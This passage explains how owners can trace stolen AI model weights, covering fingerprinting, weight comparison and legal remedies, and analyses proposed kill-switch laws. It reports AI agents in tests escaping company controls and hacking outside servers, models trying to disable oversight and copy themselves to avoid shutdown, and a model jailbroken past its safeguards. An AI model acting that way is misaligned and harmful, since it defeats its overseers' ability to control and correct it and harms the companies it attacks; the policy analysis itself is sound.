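Asking more questions can compensate for many forgotten answers. Marrable would also want many spare questions, because a host that has seen one in a court filing can block it. If Marrable gave each customer's copy a different set, a match would show whose copy had leaked.

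In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, without making it noticeably worse. The fingerprints persisted after ordinary further training.

Fingerprints are less reliable when a thief tries to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods as a dishonest host might. They defeated all ten while keeping the models useful to customers. A host can, for example, filter out strange questions or suppress answers that look out of place. A failed fingerprint test is therefore poor evidence that a model wasn't copied, but a clear match is still strong evidence of copying if the owner can prove that it chose the test questions beforehand.

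#### Comparing answers and weights

An owner who has not fingerprinted a model can compare its answers to ordinary questions with those of a suspected copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether a service is running the model it advertises. With about ten answers per question, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. In tests of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

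This test is more useful to a buyer than to a theft victim. It detects any difference, and a thief who has retrained a stolen model will have introduced many. A match would be suspicious, but a mismatch would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't stolen.

An owner who can obtain the suspect model's weights can learn more by comparing them with the original's. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI measured how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. It reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match, and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei denied it. A high correlation is weak evidence of copying without data on how often unrelated models of similar design score as high.

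Marrable built its crack-finder by training an open-weight model further, so a rival that honestly started from the same model would have very similar weights. To show copying, Marrable would need to subtract the original model's weights from both files and compare only the changes each company had made. If those changes matched too, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

Reading the hidden mark that Brown and colleagues proposed also requires access to the file.

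### What the law can get back

#### Takedown notices

If the copy appears on a public website, the quickest remedy is a takedown notice. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that promptly removes material after a copyright owner's complaint is protected from liability for it. The person who posted the material can object, and the host may then restore it unless the owner sues.

Meta used this procedure after LLaMA leaked in 2023. The code-sharing site GitHub removed a program that helped people download the weights, but the torrent kept working. The procedure also depends on the owner having a copyright, and it isn't settled whether American copyright protects weights, since an automatic process produces them. Marrable could also complain under a site's own rules, which may ban stolen files regardless of copyright.

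#### Injunctions and seizures

Trade-secret law doesn't depend on copyright. An owner can sue someone who took secret, valuable information, or who acquired it and had reason to know it was stolen. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, though, and a defendant's lawyer would certainly argue that Marrable didn't, because it left its weights unencrypted and an old account open.

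The usual court order is an *injunction*, which forbids someone to use the information or requires them to return it. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, accused Uber of benefiting from about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before leaving Waymo. A federal judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from its work on laser sensors. Uber settled the following year by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. The order worked because Uber was a known company within the court's reach and had a lot to lose.

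The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a federal judge order a seizure without warning the other side, who might otherwise hide the file, but only in extraordinary circumstances. The owner has to show that an ordinary order would fail and say, as far as possible, where the material is. In *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), a former employee accused of taking client lists had ignored the court's earlier orders. The judge sent federal marshals to copy the lists for the court and delete them from the employee's computer.

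That is the closest of these remedies to getting a file back, but it requires the owner to know a lot. The marshals had a name, an address and one computer. If Marrable's intruder had already sent the weights to a friend, a seizure would recover only the intruder's copy.

#### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the maker of the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC said the company had misled users about its facial recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures.

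No one had stolen Everalbum's models, so the case is only a partial precedent. It does establish that a regulator can require a company to delete a trained model along with improperly used data, which matters if a rival trains a new model on Marrable's stolen photographs. But the company holding the model carries out the deletion itself, and an outsider would have trouble confirming that nobody had kept a backup.

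#### Prosecutions

The police can do things a company can't, such as search a home or demand records from an internet provider. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that they can help convict an insider. Google's records tied the uploaded documents to Ding's account, and part of his conviction still stands.

A conviction punishes the thief and may discourage other employees, but it doesn't delete copies that the thief has passed on. Prosecutors also need to identify the thief and get them into court, which is difficult if they live in a country that won't extradite its citizens. The police have a suspect if Marrable's former contractor took the crack-finding weights, but if a stranger abroad used the contractor's login, the logs may lead only to a rented server.

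## Laws that would require a shutdown switch for AI

Courts and prosecutors can act against a model thief only after someone has identified the thief. Since July 2026, members of Congress have proposed requiring AI companies to be able to switch off their own models, and the main bill would let the government order them to do so. The lawmakers were responding to a security test at OpenAI in which AI agents escaped the company's controls and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing hub. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, put forward the AI Kill Switch Act.

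The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted a vote before this Congress ends on January 3. Without one, the sponsors would have to introduce the bill again.

### Who would have to keep a switch

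The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to others over a network, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

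According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the revenue test would probably limit the bill to major developers and systems builders. The bill could therefore cover a large software company whose product runs on someone else's model, even though the company could switch off only its product, not the model.

Marrable has sixty employees and is far too small to be covered. Even a very expensive crack-finder would be exempt if only Marrable's own inspectors used it, because the company would not be offering it to anyone else. Suppose instead that a much larger Marrable has spent $150 million on computing for its crack-finder, sells highway departments online access to it, and earned $600 million from it last year.

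The thresholds could change, because the Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and utilities. CISA would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the importance of a company's work to national security, and how the company makes its weights available.

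Lieu says the current text does not affect open-weight models, because people who download them can change them however they like. In an interview reproduced in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he left open adding them to the bill's "alert system" later. But the text does not explicitly exempt open-weight models. A company that published a model's weights and also earned $500 million from its own hosted version would seem to meet the tests, though it could stop only the hosted version.

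### What the switch must do

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users' access, and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend individual accounts, users or patterns of use that it or the department considered risky.

Companies that run hosted models can already do most of this, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. Copies on customers' machines would be harder to shut down. If the county ran the crack-finder on a one-day lease, its copy might keep working until the following day, and Marrable could not stop an unencrypted copy at all.

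CISA would also have to consider requiring a graded response to a credible risk, such as slowing the model, cutting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The agency would have to take into account that stopping a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Its binding rules would be due within 90 days and its voluntary standards for shutting down a model within 180, so companies might have to build their switches before those standards were published.

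### Which incidents count

The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident":

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the system, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
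- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

The list does not include theft of the weights by an outsider. Its clause about weights covers only a system that obtains its own weights, so Marrable would not have to report Tuesday's intruder to the department. If the thief later sold a badly altered crack-finder, and a bridge collapsed and killed 10 people after an inspector relied on it, that might count as unintended conduct, and the department might then order Marrable to act. But Marrable could shut down only its own service, so its paying customers would lose a working crack-finder while the thief's copy kept running.

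Moran has also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which deals with theft more directly. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report security breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that supports both bills.

The list also leaves out anything that happens during *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing". The breach of Hugging Face began in a test, and OpenAI had not released the model, as Broadband Breakfast points out. OpenAI would have a good argument that the bill did not apply, partly because an unreleased model has no outside users or revenue. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent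 on another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing".

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked outside companies during cybersecurity tests, and the same exclusion could apply to those hacks. The June suspension, which Lieu's office gives as the other reason for the bill, doesn't fit the list well either. Researchers had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, and the bill counts a bypass by a user as an incident only if it leads to one of the listed events.

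### From a report to an order

Suppose the larger Marrable lets its model control traffic signals, so that it can close a bridge when it finds a dangerous crack. After an update, the model keeps closing safe bridges even when highway staff tell it to reopen them. This is disobedience in critical infrastructure, so Marrable must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The government could act sooner if it learned of the problem another way:

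1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders Marrable to take action in proportion to the danger. The order might only disconnect the model from the signals, or it might shut down the crack-finder for everyone.
3. Marrable carries out the order as soon as practicable. It must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check, for example by inspecting its servers, and the secretary reports the incident to Congress.
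4. Marrable has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal.
5. Within 60 days of the order, Marrable can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

If the order came on a Monday morning and Marrable appealed to the secretary on Wednesday, it might not get an answer until the next Monday. It could presumably ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime.

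Because the weights must be preserved, the shutdown is reversible. Investigators could examine the exact model that misbehaved, and Marrable could restart it once the secretary allowed that. However, the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting one, so normal service could resume only if the secretary reconsidered or the court intervened.

After notice and a chance for a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger Marrable earns about $1.6 million a day from its model, so defying an order could cost it about 12 times what the model earns. The bill excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

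### Other proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, and that Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay. The objection did not defeat the bill, and Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced one with the same name in the House on September 24.

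The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would allow the government to act earlier than the AI Kill Switch Act would. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An order under the AI Kill Switch Act requires a finding that an incident has already occurred, although most of the listed incidents need not have harmed anyone. The definition of risk in the US House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026) includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which fits the Hugging Face breach fairly closely.

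As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting, where California and New York already have laws. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep stronger state protections in place. Lieu also opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 15. The bill deals with AI agents and would not give anyone the power to order a shutdown. NIST would develop guidelines for finding agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built them, and monitoring and controlling what they do. WLRN described quick action as unlikely because the House had only that week left before its election break.

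Such guidelines would help Marrable with an agent that a departed contractor had left running, which an order to a model's developer would not identify. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79% of organisations in a survey by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%.

A British member of Parliament has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system or a data centre running one. The government would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. The amendment was still only a proposal when Mondaq described it in July 2026.

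The British wording could cover some stolen models that the American bill would miss, because the order could go to whoever runs the computers. If officials traced a dangerous stolen model to a British data centre, they might be able to have it switched off without the thief's cooperation. They would be much less likely to stop a copy on a private machine.

### The supporters' case

The sponsors argue that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, adds that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid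 a shutdown. A company might therefore discover during an emergency that its switch doesn't work, which is a good reason to require and test one in advance.

Supporters also deny that the bill would hold back AI. Lieu compares it to car crash tests and says it would not slow model development. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that brakes allow cars to go fast, and that customers will trust agents more if developers can stop them. His point about trust is plausible for a bank or a hospital choosing a supplier, but it is less clear that the bill would increase that trust, since providers can already show customers how they suspend a model.

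Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the June suspension showed the government can already shut down a leading model but has no standard for when it should. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* likewise objects that there was no published threshold, no independent review and no way to contest the order's scope. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a list of incidents, a report to Congress and a route to court.

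The bill would not repeal or restrict the export-control powers that the Commerce Department relied on in June, so an administration that disliked the new procedure could keep sending export-control letters. If Congress wants the bill to replace improvised shutdowns, it needs to state that the new procedure is the only one for models like these.

### The critics' case

#### A new way in for attackers

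CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls a mandatory switch a deliberately engineered weakness. Like Nvidia's security chief, the article compares the switch to the Clipper chip, but it concedes that an AI switch could stop a service without revealing anyone's messages. It warns that hackers who gained control of the switch could disable banks, power grids and water systems that rely on the same models.

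Supporters can answer that the government would not hold a switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order, and that the bill gives the department no direct access to servers and no universal off button. Providers already have the controls a hacker would want, so the added danger is probably small for a model on its owner's servers. The danger would grow if companies replaced many separate controls with one that stopped every copy at every cloud provider. Companies would also need a reliable way to recognise a forged order.

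#### Vague triggers

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published by Lawfare, argues that kill-switch proposals still leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the decision-maker and the measures, but its triggers are broad. If an agent that should book the cheapest bridge crew keeps choosing the nearest one, it is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. Read literally, the Act would count this as a loss-of-control scenario, and a provider with millions of customers would have a great many to report.

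The requirement that an order be proportionate would protect companies from a shutdown over a mistake in booking a crew, but it doesn't narrow the duty to report. Congress could fix this by limiting the definition of loss of control to cases that create a risk of serious harm.

CyberScoop also considers revenue and computing costs a poor measure of danger. Both are easy to check, which is useful in a law, but a small company's model could be just as good at breaking into networks. CISA could adjust the thresholds every year, though this would add to the discretion that the article objects to.

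#### Political misuse

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the administration in office would decide when to use the power. Small Wars Journal describes open political hostility toward Anthropic at the time of the June order. The secretary would have to consult two other officials before shutting down a company's main product, but would not need their agreement or any outside finding.

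Court review and the report to Congress would discourage abuse, but both would come after the order. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, concludes that rules requiring approval of AI models may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair hearing before the government takes something away. An emergency shutdown without a prior hearing would probably raise similar questions, though courts usually give officials more discretion in an emergency.

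Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also raises concerns about free speech. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that a mandatory switch over any communications technology is extremely dangerous if abused. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears.

A government could also fail to use the power when it should. In April 2026 President Trump said "there should be" when asked whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In September he said the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world was a hoax. A secretary under a president with that view might be slow to order a shutdown. The bill's other duties, to maintain a switch and report incidents, would still apply.

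#### Lost trust abroad

CyberScoop asks why a foreign government would rely on American agents that Washington could switch off. European governments are already looking for alternatives. After the June suspension, a law with published conditions might reassure them more than the present situation does. But the bill would give foreign customers no right to contest an order, and it would require companies to maintain the ability to cut them off.

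#### Whether it would work

Thierer doubts that the government could use the bill to stop a cyber intrusion in time. The reporting deadline supports his view, because an agent can do its damage in hours and a company could lawfully take 15 days to report it. In a fast-moving attack, the company's own staff would have to use the switch, so the duty to maintain one is likely to matter more than the government's power to give orders.

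Thierer also warns that companies may meet the official minimum and stop competing to be safer, and that American law does not govern Chinese systems. Most safety rules have the first problem, and lawmakers usually respond by raising the minimum. The second is a real limit, but the definition of a covered company does not depend on nationality, and a foreign company that sells a hosted model to Americans could lose that business.

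Shutdowns would also harm customers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could suddenly disrupt the work built on it. Customers would probably bear the losses themselves. Anthropic's standard terms, for instance, let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses, and the bill provides no compensation.

### Who holds the switch

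California's phone law lets the phone's owner decide whether to turn on the switch and when to use it. Officials who want to cut off someone's phone service generally need a judge's order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would hold the switch, customers could not opt out, and the secretary could order its use without a judge's approval.

The owner of a stolen phone has every reason to lock it, but Marrable would have reasons to delay shutting down its crack-finder, which earns $1.6 million a day. A highway department whose copy works well would also not want to lose it just because bridges had closed in another state. Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to require a shutdown.

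The secretary could still have to answer to a judge promptly. California's rule on phone service let an agency act first in an emergency and go to a court within hours. Congress could similarly let the secretary stop an AI model at once, but have the order lapse unless a court approved it within a few days. The government would then have to justify keeping the model off.
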